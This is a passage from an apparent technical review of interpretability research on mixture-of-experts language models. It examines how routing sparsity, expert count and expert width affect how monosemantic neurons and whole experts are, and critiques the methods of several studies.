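Some of that difference may come from longer training. Yang and colleagues started their modified design, MoE-X, from the weights of a trained dense model. They probably did the same for the standard MoE, because its scores are identical to those of MoE-X without the two modifications. When they trained the dense model for longer to make the comparison fairer, its coverage rose to 0.377.

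Training MoE-X from scratch removes this advantage. Its coverage was then 0.398, slightly above the dense model with extra training, but its neurons were slightly worse at reconstructing the board (0.657 compared with 0.674). MoE-X also uses ReLU and a special router, so we can't attribute even its small advantage in coverage to ordinary routing.

In a preliminary experiment by Yang and colleagues, a dense model widened to 8,192 neurons per layer had a coverage of 0.53, higher than the standard MoE with 16,384. In the main comparison, a dense model with 4,096 neurons per layer scored only 0.356. The first result suggests that extra width can help more than routing, but the gap between the two dense models is surprisingly large, so the experiments may have used different training or evaluation settings.

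The preliminary experiment also found that reducing the number of active neurons usually raised coverage, although the most extreme sparsity wasn't always best. But in the main comparison, replacing the dense model's activation function with ReLU lowered its coverage from 0.356 to 0.312.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) give clearer evidence for enforced sparsity. They trained 35 small language models on children's stories with the same random seed and data order, varying the width of the feed-forward layers and how many neurons could be active on each token. For four of the models, they tested how accurately a language model's descriptions of 100 randomly chosen neurons predicted which texts would activate those neurons. Random guessing would be right half the time.

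| Model | Neurons per layer | Active limit | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow dense | 256 | None | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | None | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Wide dense | 8,192 | None | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Wide with enforced sparsity | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

Widening the model from 1,024 to 8,192 neurons raised accuracy by 0.06, with overlapping confidence intervals. This eightfold increase matches the ratio of OLMoE's total neurons to its active ones. Limiting the wide model to eight active neurons raised accuracy by another 0.20. Because the neurons were a random sample, the wider models didn't have more chances at a high score. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the improvement came from sparsity, not width.

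None of these models has a router, so neurons can become much easier to interpret without one. *TopK Language Models* (2025) applies the same kind of limit to selected layers and reports neurons with clear meanings, though this requires a moderately larger model. But activating eight of 8,192 neurons is far sparser than an ordinary MoE layer. OLMoE runs an eighth of its neurons on each token, and most of those have nonzero activations. The result shows that strong sparsity can help, but not how much standard routing does.

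Mankash and colleagues compared a dense model with a standard MoE trained on the same 10 billion tokens, with nearly equal computation per token. The MoE had 3.5 times as many parameters and predicted text better, but the individual coordinates of its layer outputs were harder to describe. The descriptions scored 0.268 for the MoE and 0.375 for the dense model, where 1 means a perfect fit and 0 means they fit no better than descriptions of other coordinates. A third model, in which each expert wrote to its own output coordinate, scored 0.523 with fewer parameters than the standard MoE.

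Extra parameters and routing therefore don't make every part of a model easier to interpret. The result doesn't contradict the probing studies, because the neurons inside an expert could be monosemantic even if several experts write unrelated information to the same output coordinate.

Hash and random routing are the least explored parts of the experiment. *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* (2024) compared learned routers with two alternatives: routers fixed at their random initial weights, which resemble hash routing, and routers given new random weights at every training step. The fixed routers predicted text almost as well as the learned ones. The model could still develop specialized experts because its embeddings, the input vectors that represent tokens, could adapt to the router. On one dataset, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 7% to 18% higher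 with new random weights at every step than with fixed weights. A consistent division of tokens therefore seems to matter more for prediction than whether the router learns it. This has not been tested for the clarity of neurons.

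## How do expert count, expert width and routing sparsity each matter?

An MoE layer has three main settings: the number of experts $E$, the width $m$ of each expert, and the number $k$ that run on each token. Changing any one of them also changes the number of total or active parameters, so it is hard to attribute an effect to one setting. Herbst and colleagues found cleaner neurons in models with sparser routing, but the model with the sparsest routing also had the narrowest experts, and their scoring method is biased towards models with many experts. Experts with only one neuron still often seem to mix concepts. Dividing a layer more finely also has drawbacks, because several experts may need copies of the same feature, and some meanings may exist only in combinations of experts.

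### How the settings are tied together

If the number of layers and the residual stream width are fixed, the number of expert parameters is proportional to the number of neurons. A layer has $Em$ neurons in total and runs $km$ of them on each token. The table starts from OLMoE's settings.

| Change | $E$ | $m$ | $k$ | Total neurons | Active neurons | $k/E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 1,024 | 8 | 65,536 | 8,192 | 1/8 |
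| Double $E$ | 128 | 1,024 | 8 | 131,072 | 8,192 | 1/16 |
| Halve $m$, double $E$ | 128 | 512 | 8 | 65,536 | 4,096 | 1/16 |
| Halve $k$ | 64 | 1,024 | 4 | 65,536 | 4,096 | 1/16 |
| Halve $m$, double $E$ and $k$ | 128 | 512 | 16 | 65,536 | 8,192 | 1/8 |

Three of these changes halve $k/E$, but doubling $E$ adds neurons, while the other two make the layer run fewer of them. Each could therefore affect interpretability differently, even though the routing sparsity is the same.

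The ratio $k/E$ equals $km/Em$, the share of the layer's neurons that run on a token, so routing sparsity cannot change while the total and active parameters both stay fixed. The layer can still be divided more finely. The last row splits every expert in two and selects twice as many, which leaves both parameter counts and the routing sparsity unchanged. *The power of fine-grained experts* (Boix-Adsera and Rigollet, 2025) stresses the difference between routing sparsity and how finely the layer is divided. Its examples include Qwen1.5-MoE, which selects 4 of 64 experts, and Llama-4 Scout, which selects 1 of 16. Both have a $k/E$ of 1/16, but only Qwen1.5-MoE can combine experts.

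### Routing sparsity in trained models

Herbst and colleagues report that one-neuron probes score higher in models with sparser routing. Mixtral-8x7B, with a $k/E$ of 0.25, scores noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose $k/E$ is about 0.06. They conclude that neurons become increasingly monosemantic as routing becomes sparser, and suggest that extreme sparsity may be the key to fully monosemantic models.

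The study held none of the other settings fixed. Mixtral's experts have 14,336 neurons each and Qwen3's have 768. The models also differ in developer and training data, and Mixtral runs almost five times as many expert neurons per layer on each token. Mixtral was also the only model the researchers compressed to 8-bit precision. The total number of neurons per layer is similar, at 114,688 in Mixtral and 98,304 in Qwen3, so a larger total doesn't explain Qwen3's higher scores.

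The scoring method may explain some of the difference. It takes the best result across experts, and models with sparser routing tend to have more experts and fewer test tokens for each. The table shows roughly how well the best probe would do by luck if every probe were right on 85% of tokens in the long run and tokens were spread evenly across experts, as in the earlier estimate for OLMoE.

| Model | $k/E$ | Experts to probe | Test tokens per expert | Best accuracy by luck |
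|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.25 | 256 | 312 | 90% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.125 | 1,024 | 156 | 93% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.06 | 6,144 | 78 | 97% |

So the trend would appear even if the neurons in all three models were equally good. As before, this probably overstates the effect of luck, but we can't tell from the published trend how much of the difference would remain after correcting for luck.

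Two pairs of the other models would allow a better comparison, because expert width differs within each pair while routing sparsity is nearly constant. OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b both have a $k/E$ of 1/8, with 1,024 and 2,880 neurons per expert. Qwen3 and GLM-4.7-Flash both have a $k/E$ of about 0.06, with 768 and 1,536 neurons per expert. Training data would still differ within each pair. Herbst and colleagues instead grouped the models by $k/E$, which hides any effect of width.

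Herbst and colleagues also report a trend for whole experts. A language model described each expert in selected layers of three models, and a second language model tested the descriptions on new text. The descriptions worked best for Qwen3, which has the sparsest routing of the three. They contrast it with "denser MoEs like ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B", whose scores were slightly lower and more variable. By their own counts, however, ERNIE selects 6 of 66 experts, or about 9%, while OLMoE, the third model, selects 12.5%. Three models are too few to establish a trend, especially when the example of denser routing is not the densest of them.

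An experiment on reward models, which predict which of two responses people prefer, comes closer to isolating the effect of sparse routing. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, kept the architecture and data fixed and changed only the training objective. Each expert was a single linear scoring function on top of a frozen language model. The router gave every expert a positive weight, so there was no $k$, but a penalty could push nearly all the weight onto a few experts.

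The training data came from forums in four categories: academic, professional, cooking and fiction. Wang and colleagues labelled each of five experts with the most common category among the prompts on which it received the most weight. They then measured each expert's purity, the share of its 50 highest-weighted test prompts that belonged to that category. Conventional training spread the weight almost evenly across experts and gave an average purity of 60.8%. Purity rose to 84.8% with three added penalties, which encouraged sparse weights, balanced use of the experts, and differences in how the experts scored responses.

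Sparse weights alone were not enough to make the experts coherent. In a series of single runs, the sparsity and balance penalties concentrated the weights but gave a purity of only 43%. About 41% of the test prompts were academic, so an expert labelled academic would score about 41% on random prompts. The diversity and balance penalties left the weights even and gave 49%, while all three penalties at the chosen strengths gave 86%. Single runs are noisy, and the one without any penalties reached 74%, well above the three-run average for conventional training. The pattern still suggests that sparse routing helps only if something also makes the experts different from one another. These experts have no hidden neurons, so the experiment tests the coherence of whole experts rather than individual neurons.

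For neurons, the strongest evidence that sparsity helps still comes from Korznikov and colleagues' models, which have no router. These models allow only eight of 8,192 neurons to be active, which is like halving $k$ ten times.

### Adding more experts

*Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) argues for using many experts. A model with few experts has to assign unrelated concepts to each one, so training could not make every expert monosemantic. With more experts, each concept is more likely to have its own.

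Wang and colleagues tested this by training reward models with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 experts on a broad collection of preferences. They kept the size of each expert fixed, so adding experts also added parameters. One language model described the prompts on which the router gave each expert the most weight, and another judged which of 200 test prompts fitted each description. The correlation between these judgments and the router's weights rose up to 30 experts and then levelled off. Wang and colleagues interpret 30 experts as the finest division of the prompts that the data, training objective and description method could reliably support.

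However, the experts' accuracy advantage on their own prompts shrank steadily as the number of experts grew. This advantage is each expert's accuracy on the tenth of test prompts where the router gave it the most weight, compared with the average accuracy of all experts. The router could still sort prompts into describable groups even as the advantage shrank.

The likely cause, as Wang and colleagues suggest, is that adding experts leaves each one with less training signal. They trained on 36,000 preference pairs. If the load is even, each expert gets 3,600 pairs when there are 10 experts but only 720 when there are 50. Language models train on far more data, so the peak at 30 doesn't indicate how many experts they should have. The study also ran each setting only once. Its more general lesson is that the best number of experts depends on whether one describes the inputs the router sends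 them or what they do with those inputs.

Chaudhari and colleagues found that toy networks with more experts had fewer features per dimension, but their experts were also narrower. None of these studies trained language models that differ only in expert count and then examined their neurons.

### Experts with a single neuron

The narrowest possible expert has one hidden neuron, so the expert is exactly as monosemantic or polysemantic as that neuron. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained models of 76 to 84 million parameters on Wikipedia text. Each model had eight layers of 1,024 such experts, or 8,192 in all. Each layer ran about twelve experts per token, so $k/E$ was roughly 1%.

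Ternovtsii and Bilak call the experts "monosemantic by construction" because each one reads one direction of the residual stream and writes along another. The phrase describes the experts' structure. An expert could still have several meanings, because one direction can overlap with many features. To find out what the experts did, the researchers used the matrix that produces the model's predictions to convert each expert's output direction into scores for words, then inspected the ten highest-scoring words for each expert by hand.

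| Judgment | Share of experts |
|---|---|
| Words all from one coherent category | 15% |
| Reads one concept and writes another, such as suffixes after verb stems | 8% |
| Common words and tokenizer artefacts | 12% |
| Moderately polysemantic | 65% |

The 65% is a rough judgment about outputs. It covers every expert that didn't fit the other groups, and Ternovtsii and Bilak give no criterion for "moderately". When inspecting the experts, they also didn't test what activates them. An expert that runs only on medical text but promotes a mixture of words would therefore count as polysemantic, while one that responds to several unrelated contexts but always promotes dates would count as monosemantic. An automatic method that grouped experts by the words they promote left 73.5% outside any group. This fits the manual result, although the method would also leave out an expert with a clear but unusual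 speciality.

The clearest labels predicted the experts' effects. Blocking one expert whose words were about time reduced the probability of such words by 34% on relevant prompts, while blocking a random expert had no effect. Reducing the width to one neuron made some experts clean, but not most. These models are small, and larger ones might divide features differently.

Park and colleagues went much further in the number of experts, with 262,144 per layer. They did so by building each expert from two interchangeable parts. In one version, a layer stores 512 lower halves and 512 upper halves, and each of the 512 × 512 pairs counts as an expert:

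$$f_{ij}(x) = V_j\,\sigma(U_i x + b_i) + c_j.$$

The matrix $U_i$ and bias $b_i$ belong to lower half $i$, $V_j$ and $c_j$ belong to upper half $j$, and $\sigma$ is the activation function. The hidden neurons depend only on $i$, so the 512 experts with the same $i$ share the same neurons. If a neuron responds to two unrelated concepts in one of these experts, it does so in all of them. The layer therefore has far fewer independent sets of neurons than experts.

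Park and colleagues report that different groups of experts hold mutually exclusive knowledge. The researchers could also change the model's knowledge of particular domains and languages without degrading its general performance. These findings concern groups, and a single expert in a biology group could still mix several biological concepts. Monet and PEER, whose experts have one neuron each, had low coverage scores in Yang and colleagues' chess comparison, which is further evidence that a very large number of experts does not guarantee monosemantic neurons.

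### Features that many experts need

Some features, such as those for grammar, are useful on almost any text. A dense layer can apply one copy of such a feature to every token, but in an MoE layer a copy in one expert is useless on tokens that go to other experts, so several experts may each need their own.

Researchers have measured this duplication most directly in SAEs. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) divided an SAE's latents among experts and sent each activation vector to one of them. It counted a latent as a near-duplicate if its output direction had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with another latent's. An ordinary SAE had essentially no near-duplicates, while the SAEs with 16 to 128 experts had 5% to 10%. Duplication generally increased with the number of experts. Mudide and colleagues argue that some duplication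 is unavoidable, because no division of the features into clusters can ensure that features from different clusters never occur together.

How much duplicate latents hurt reconstruction depends on what the comparison holds fixed. With 24,576 latents in total, the SAEs with experts reconstructed activations less accurately than an ordinary SAE. When each expert had 24,576 latents of its own, they did better than an ordinary SAE that used the same computation, because the extra latents more than made up for the duplicates.

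Selecting more than one expert greatly reduces duplication among latents. *Beyond Redundancy* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways to divide 24,576 latents: 1 of 32 experts active, 2 of 64, 4 of 128, and 8 of 256. Each made 768 latents available per input, so total size, active size and routing sparsity were constant. The SAEs with two or more active experts reconstructed activations more accurately, and descriptions of their latents predicted activations better. These SAEs also scaled their input weights differently, which accounts for part of the improvement. But even without that change, SAEs with two or more active experts had far fewer near-duplicates than those with one. Selecting more than two brought little further gain in accuracy.

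This result is the closest available test of the effect of finer division alone. A possible explanation is that a single active expert has to supply every common feature, while two active experts can divide those features between them. However, the result comes from auxiliary networks trained to reconstruct activations, and experts in a language model also have to compute new features.

Language models also show signs of duplication. In some OLMoE layers, roughly 40 of the 64 experts predict the same concept almost equally well. OLMoE would need copies of a feature in 57 of the 64 experts to guarantee that any eight the router selects include at least one copy. The router could avoid this duplication by sending nearly every token to one expert that holds the common features, but the load-balancing loss discourages that.

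*SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) points towards less duplication. It examined about a million latents and counted how many experts dominated each. In every layer, more than half of the latents had exactly one dominant expert, and almost none had four. Many features may therefore belong mainly to one expert. But a feature spread evenly over many experts might have no dominant expert, so this count alone can't rule out widespread copying.

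Copies of common features take up a larger share of narrower experts, though copying does not itself make neurons polysemantic. If 100 common features each need a dedicated neuron in every expert, they fill about 10% of an expert with 1,024 neurons and 78% of one with 128. Specialized features then have to share the remaining neurons or disappear from the expert. A shared expert that runs on every token could hold the common features instead, but when Li and colleagues added one while keeping the number of active parameters fixed, prediction stayed about the same or became worse.

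### Meanings that experts carry together

Running several small experts at once reduces duplication, but their combination can mean something that no single expert does. A commenter on *Interpretable by Construction*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong about building models from tiny experts, gave an example with two units. The first is active alone for "dog", the second is active alone for "cat", and both are active for "bird". Someone who examined only the strongest examples of each unit might label them "dog" and "cat" and miss that together they represent "bird".

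The post's author replied that the model could use up to 12 experts per layer on each token, which leaves plenty of room for such codes. The author proposed testing pairs of experts that often run together, arguing that if the experts are monosemantic, the joint distribution of their activations should be close to the product of their separate distributions.

That test would give false positives, because monosemantic experts can be correlated when their concepts are. An expert for French text and one for accented letters would often activate together without having a combined meaning. A better test would check whether the pair predicts a concept that a weighted sum of the two activations does not. In the animal example, the product of the two activations identifies "bird" directly. If the product also predicted a concept in a trained model much better than the sum did, that would be evidence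 of a combined meaning.

Combinations of experts can also be easy to interpret. Boix-Adsera and Rigollet imagine a model that answers questions on three topics in three languages. If only one expert runs at a time, the model needs nine experts, one for each pairing of topic and language. If two run at a time, it needs six, three for topics and three for languages. A French biology question then uses the French expert and the biology expert, and each can still be interpreted on its own.

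Boix-Adsera and Rigollet prove that such reuse can make layers far more expressive. Under certain conditions, a layer with many more possible sets of experts can compute functions that a layer with fewer sets and the same number of active parameters cannot approximate. The router can select $\binom{E}{k}$ different sets, which is about 4.4 billion for OLMoE. Splitting each expert in two and selecting 16 of 128 would raise this to about 9.3 × 10¹⁹ without changing the number of total or active parameters.

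The theorem doesn't require experts to have recognizable meanings like "French" or "biology". In the simplest version of the proof, each expert always outputs the same random vector, so the layer's output depends only on which set of experts the router selects. The layer still sums these vectors, but no expert has a natural description of its own. Finer division therefore allows combinations of experts with recognizable meanings and combinations of experts without them, and the theorem doesn't predict which kind training will produce. Selecting a single expert would rule out combinations within a layer, but that setting also has the most duplication in SAEs.

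### Would developers choose the most interpretable settings?

Sparser routing can also improve prediction, which gives developers a reason to adopt it whether or not it makes neurons cleaner. Li and colleagues found that prediction kept improving as they added total parameters at a fixed active size, up to the sparsest model they tested, which ran only 1/128 of its expert neurons on each token. They recommend choosing the expert width first, based on the number of active parameters, and then adding as many experts as memory allows. Adding experts this way is the "double $E$" row of the table, which makes routing sparser without reducing the active width.

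Models predicted best with experts of moderate width. With 50 million active parameters, the best models divided the active width among two to four experts. The best number rose to four to eight with 110 million and to at least eight with 300 million, so larger models may favour an even finer division. But even the narrowest experts in the study were 1/64 as wide as a dense block, which is still much wider than a single neuron. Models that selected only one expert did worse than the overall trend would suggest.

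Very small experts also have practical drawbacks. Park and colleagues calculate that a million single-neuron PEER experts would need 4.3 billion parameters per layer with a residual stream 2,048 wide. Monet avoids this by building experts from shared halves. Boix-Adsera and Rigollet add that selecting more experts slows routing, which limits how finely developers can divide a layer with current methods. There is no agreed best number to select among the designs they list. DeepSeek-V3 uses 8 of 256 experts, and Llama-4 Maverick uses 1 of 128.

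Even with settings that predict well, a model may need a different training objective to produce clear experts, and this can reduce accuracy. The penalties that Wang and colleagues used to make experts coherent lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 70.2% on the forum data and from 84.8% to 83.8% on the broader collection. But those experts were much easier to adapt to individual users. With 50 examples, retraining only the router raised accuracy by about 26 points, compared with 10 for conventional experts. A developer who needed that flexibility might accept the lower accuracy, but probably not if average accuracy were all that mattered.

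## Does a whole expert stand for one concept?

An expert full of monosemantic neurons can still be polysemantic, because its neurons may represent unrelated concepts. Three studies from 2026 examined whole experts and reached different but compatible results, because each measured a different part of what an expert does. Herbst and colleagues could describe most experts in one short sentence each. Lasy and colleagues found that the router selects the same expert for many unrelated topics. *SAE Interprets MoE* reports some experts that concentrate on one subject, such as the programming language Java, and others that combine subjects with no obvious connection. Together, the results suggest that many experts have a recognizable speciality along with a large number of other uses.

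### Labels from an expert's strongest passages

A selected expert may contribute almost nothing, so to label each expert, Herbst and colleagues looked for the passages in which it changed the residual stream most. The size of the change on one token is the expert's routing weight times the length of its output, $g_i(x)\,\lVert f_i(x)\rVert$.

1. They took about 2 million tokens of varied text in passages of 32 tokens, and scored each passage by the expert's largest contribution to any token in it.
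2. They kept the expert's 40 highest-scoring passages.
3. They showed 20 of these to a language model, along with the three tokens that the expert's output promoted most at each peak, and asked for a description of 3 to 12 words.
4. They asked the model, in a separate step, which of 20 new passages fitted the description. Ten came from the expert's own top 40 and ten from passages on which other experts in the layer were active.

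They did this for every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and three layers each of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 1,100 experts in total. Most descriptions had an F1 above 0.8, and Qwen3's often exceeded 0.9. An expert in OLMoE's last layer closes brackets in LaTeX, and its description had a perfect score. The layer before it has an expert for the rules of role-playing games, and a late layer of Qwen3 has one for the provinces, counties and districts of Iran.

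These descriptions cover a very small part of each expert's activity. Two million tokens make about 62,500 passages, so the top 40 are the strongest 0.06%. The positive test passages come from the same 40. In OLMoE, an expert with an average load would run on about 250,000 of the 2 million tokens. A high score shows that the expert's strongest contributions have something in common, but the rest of its contributions could be quite different.

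Herbst and colleagues examined five experts with low scores and traced each failure to the description. The model described one OLMoE expert as completing common abbreviations, because "i.e." appeared in 11 of the 20 passages it was given. The expert also completed words, such as "An" to "Answers" and "j" to "jungle", as well as file paths and web addresses, so the description fitted only three of the ten positive test passages. This expert could be said to have one job, completing a string from its first characters, or several.

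They also tested whether the labels predict an expert's effect on the output. A language model used the labels of 30 randomly chosen OLMoE experts to write 20 prompts per expert, each with a word that should activate the expert and a target word that the expert should promote. In "the elephant in the room", for example, the second "the" should lead an expert for idioms to promote "room". The expert was usually among the eight that contributed most to the target word's score, and was sometimes the largest contributor. In 80% of cases, the expert did not run on prompts written for other experts.

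The 80% is less impressive than it looks, because OLMoE runs only 8 of its 64 experts on each token, so an average expert is inactive on 87.5% of tokens anyway. Ranking in the top eight also shows little more than that the expert ran and promoted the expected word, since the 56 inactive experts contribute nothing. But an arbitrary expert would run only one time in eight, so the labels do identify inputs on which an expert is unusually likely to run and promote the expected word. The prompts came from the labels, so the test could not reveal any other functions the experts have.

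### Tasks rather than subjects

Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialize in narrow tasks, such as completing chemical suffixes, continuing phrases after "and" or "or", supplying patent vocabulary, and closing LaTeX brackets. Even an expert that works in only one subject may be easier to describe by the operation it performs there.

To check this without relying on written labels, they grouped the model's vocabulary into clusters of similar tokens. They then measured how much the tokens each expert receives differ from the average for its layer, and did the same for the tokens its output promotes. Scores range from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap). With 5,000 clusters, three OLMoE experts had the following scores.

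| Expert | Tokens received | Tokens promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Closing LaTeX brackets | 0.065 | 0.349 |
| Role-playing games | 0.102 | 0.417 |
| Asian and African names | 0.176 | 0.130 |

The expert for role-playing games mostly receives common words such as "and", "of" and "into", at points where game terms are likely to follow. Someone who looked only at its input tokens might mistake it for a grammar expert. By contrast, the expert for names receives distinctive fragments of names and promotes a wide variety of other fragments.

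In late layers, the scores for promoted tokens were much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which Herbst and colleagues take as evidence that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects. This is weak evidence. Merging clusters can hide a difference between two distributions but cannot create one, so finer clusters tend to raise any expert's score. Comparing the scores for received and promoted tokens gives better evidence because both use the same clusters.

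Lasy and colleagues also found little sign of experts for broad subjects. They ran about 10 million tokens from 16 sources, including scientific papers, legal texts and computer code, through gpt-oss-20b. If the model had separate experts for law and for medicine, a few experts would receive most of the text from each of those sources. Some experts did strongly prefer one source, but most received text from each source at or a little below its overall rate. The two studies disagree about whether the narrower tasks that each expert performs are related.

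### Why unrelated topics might share an expert

A layer has far fewer experts than text has topics, so many topics must share an expert. Lasy and colleagues distinguish two ways this could happen. Under the domain specialization hypothesis, similar topics share an expert, so one expert might handle anatomy, diseases and medical procedures. Under the superposed specialization hypothesis, an expert handles a collection of largely unrelated topics.

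One argument for superposed specialization is that it limits interference. A medical article can activate features of anatomy, diseases and procedures at the same time, and these features interfere with each other if one expert stores them in the same neurons. Anatomy, cooking spices and C++ code rarely occur in the same passage, so an expert can use the same neurons for all three with little interference. Another argument is that load balancing can force a router to spread one subject over many experts.

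The earlier estimate of interference showed that scattering related features across experts is a disadvantage when a layer runs only one expert, because the layer then misses most of the active features. Running four or eight experts per token reduces this problem, so the interference argument for mixing topics within an expert is stronger for gpt-oss and OLMoE than for models that select a single expert. Related topics may also need some of the same processing, which would be a reason to keep them together. The interference argument does not establish how far training mixes topics, and Lasy and colleagues did not measure interference inside experts.

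### Counting the topics behind an expert's selection

To find out which topics lead the router to an expert, Lasy and colleagues used SAEs trained on the residual stream. They started from the expert's routing margin $m_i(x)$, which is its router score minus the score it has to beat to be among the $k$ selected experts. For each SAE latent $f$, they estimated how much of the margin depends on that latent:

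$$c_{if}(x) = z_f(x)\; d_f \cdot \nabla_x m_i(x)$$

Here $z_f(x)$ is the latent's activation, $d_f$ is its direction in the residual stream, and the gradient gives the direction in which the margin grows fastest. A positive value means that removing the latent would make the router less likely to select the expert. They averaged the positive values over tokens routed to the expert, subtracted the average over tokens that weren't, and ranked the latents by the result. Each latent was assigned to at most one expert.

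They then took the top 20 latents for each expert, had a language model describe each latent, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. They expected an expert's 20 latents to fall into one cluster if the expert served one coherent domain, and into about 16.6 clusters if the latents were unrelated. In the deepest layer they tested in each model, the average was 10.8 clusters per expert for OLMoE and 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b. They conclude that experts have some thematic coherence but cover many separate topics.

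Neither end of that scale is quite fair. Both models select one expert in eight for each token, so an expert with an average load handles about an eighth of all tokens. If the 50 clusters were equally common and each token belonged to just one, even a router that sorted tokens perfectly by cluster would have to give each expert about six clusters. If those six were neighbours, the expert would specialise in one broad domain even though its latents fell into more than one cluster.

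The random baseline of 16.6 clusters assumes that all clusters are the same size. If ten of the 50 clusters contained 80% of the latents, 20 latents chosen at random would fall into only about 12 clusters, close to the measured values. Shuffling the actual latents among the experts and counting the clusters again would give a better baseline. The results clearly rule out experts whose latents all describe the same narrow topic, but they don't establish how much more coherent an expert is than a random set of latents.

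The clusters also depend on how the language model describes the latents. An expert that closes brackets in C++, LaTeX and bibliographies would probably have latents in three clusters, even though it performs only one operation. Lasy and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave open whether experts group inputs with similar content or inputs that need similar processing. They suspect that the second may be the more productive way to understand routing.

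### Describing what gets an expert selected

RouterInterp, the method that Lasy and colleagues built on these findings, describes an expert as a list of separate uses. It takes the 45 latents that most support the expert's selection. For each, it collects passages in which the latent is active and splits them by whether the router selects the expert. A language model compares the two groups and writes one description covering all the patterns it finds.

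The description of a randomly chosen expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b lists injuries and medical conditions, technical and structured writing, the ends of brand names, and electronic components. Other experts combine C++ preprocessor directives with spices and herbs. Many of the layer 12 expert's triggers are fragments of words, such as "bruis", "abras" and "haemat", so several of its uses may involve completing words, though Lasy and colleagues did not test this.

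They scored each description by how well a language model could use it to predict in which 15 of 100 passages the router selected the expert.

| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| RouterInterp | 0.492 | 0.602 |
| Labelling method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.383 | 0.305 |
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.299 | 0.342 |

RouterInterp scored highest in every layer tested. On OLMoE, the method of Herbst and colleagues did worse than a simple list of tokens, and 19% of its descriptions scored zero because they were too narrow. These scores are not comparable with the values above 0.8 in the original study, because this test used a stricter scorer and only 15% of its passages were positive, compared with half in the original.

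Part of RouterInterp's advantage could come from its longer descriptions. Herbst and colleagues asked for at most 12 words, while RouterInterp allows a paragraph listing every pattern found. A fairer baseline showed the language model passages with high router scores and let it list several patterns. This baseline scored 0.417 on gpt-oss-20b, so grouping the passages by latent seems to help. That fits the superposed specialization hypothesis, because a language model given an undivided set of passages tends to describe either the most common pattern or something too general.

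Even these longer descriptions leave much of the routing unexplained. In one set of results for gpt-oss-20b, RouterInterp had a precision of 0.47 and a recall of 0.64. Out of 100 passages, the scorer would flag about 20, and the router would have selected the expert in about ten of them. The scorer would miss about five other passages where the router selected the expert. The unexplained selections could involve further topics or depend on properties that are hard to put into words.

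### Dividing an output feature among the experts

The inputs that lead the router to an expert may differ from what the expert then contributes. *SAE Interprets MoE* looks at the contributions by training an SAE on the output of a whole MoE layer and tracing each latent back to the experts. The method relies on the fact that the layer's output $y$ is a weighted sum of expert outputs. If latent $\ell$ has encoder weights $w_\ell$ and bias $b_\ell$, its activation, when it is active, is

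$$w_\ell \cdot y + b_\ell = \sum_{j \in T(x)} g_j(x)\,\big(w_\ell \cdot f_j(x)\big) + b_\ell.$$

Each term in the sum is one expert's contribution, and the terms plus the bias add up exactly to the activation. If three experts contribute 3, 1 and −1 to a latent, the researchers ignore the negative contribution and assign 75% of the activation to the first expert and 25% to the second. They ignore negative contributions because the strongest ones switch the latent off, leaving no activation to divide, so the negative contributions that remained would be a biased sample.

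They then average each expert's share over all the tokens on which the latent is active. An expert dominates a latent if its average share is at least 20%. If all 128 experts contributed equally, each would have a share of 0.8%. They applied this method to three of the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, using 1.5 billion tokens and a separate SAE for each layer with 1,048,576 latents.

| Layer | One dominant expert | Two | None | Mean latents dominated per expert |
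|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57.4% | 32.5% | 7.0% | 10,786 |
| 30 | 62.1% | 23.0% | 13.6% | 9,170 |
| 46 | 56.7% | 36.0% | 3.7% | 11,439 |

Uneven routing weights don't explain this concentration. In layer 30, the expert with the largest weight had 23% of the total weight on average, while the expert that contributed most to an active latent supplied 51% of its activation. Random variation would also make contributions more uneven than the weights, but the largest contributor would then change from token to token. The same expert keeps a large share after averaging over many tokens, which is stronger evidence than the 51% figure.

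However, an expert can count as dominant with a share of only 20%, so a latent can have a single dominant expert while others supply most of its activation in smaller shares. The SAE's size also matters. With more than a million latents, many will be very specific, such as one that responds only to the comparison operator in a binary search. Tokens that match the same narrow pattern have similar residual vectors, so the router will tend to send them to the same experts. A smaller SAE with broader latents might show more sharing.

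### Does an expert have more features than neurons?

Each Qwen3 expert has 768 neurons and dominates about 9,000 to 11,000 latents on average, or 12 to 15 per neuron. If every latent were a feature the expert represents, these counts would be strong evidence of superposition inside experts.

But the number of latents per expert depends directly on the total number of latents, which the researchers chose. Even if each of the 1,048,576 latents belonged to exactly one expert, the average expert would have 8,192. With an SAE one sixteenth as large and the same pattern of dominance, the averages would be between about 570 and 720, fewer than the number of neurons. A larger SAE often splits one feature into several narrower latents, so the count can rise without the expert representing anything new. The ratio of latents to neurons therefore cannot show whether an expert is in superposition.

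The same arithmetic explains why concentrating latents in single experts doesn't make those experts monosemantic. A latent can depend on only one expert while that expert drives thousands of other latents. Whether the expert is coherent depends on what those latents have in common.

The researchers sampled up to 2,000 latents from each expert in layer 30 and had a language model describe them. For four experts, they measured the share of descriptions that fit the expert's main theme. The last column gives the same share for latents sampled from all the other experts.

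| Theme | Expert's latents | Other experts' latents |
|---|---|---|
| Java development | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| Front-end web development | 78.6% | 3.5% |
| Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
| Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

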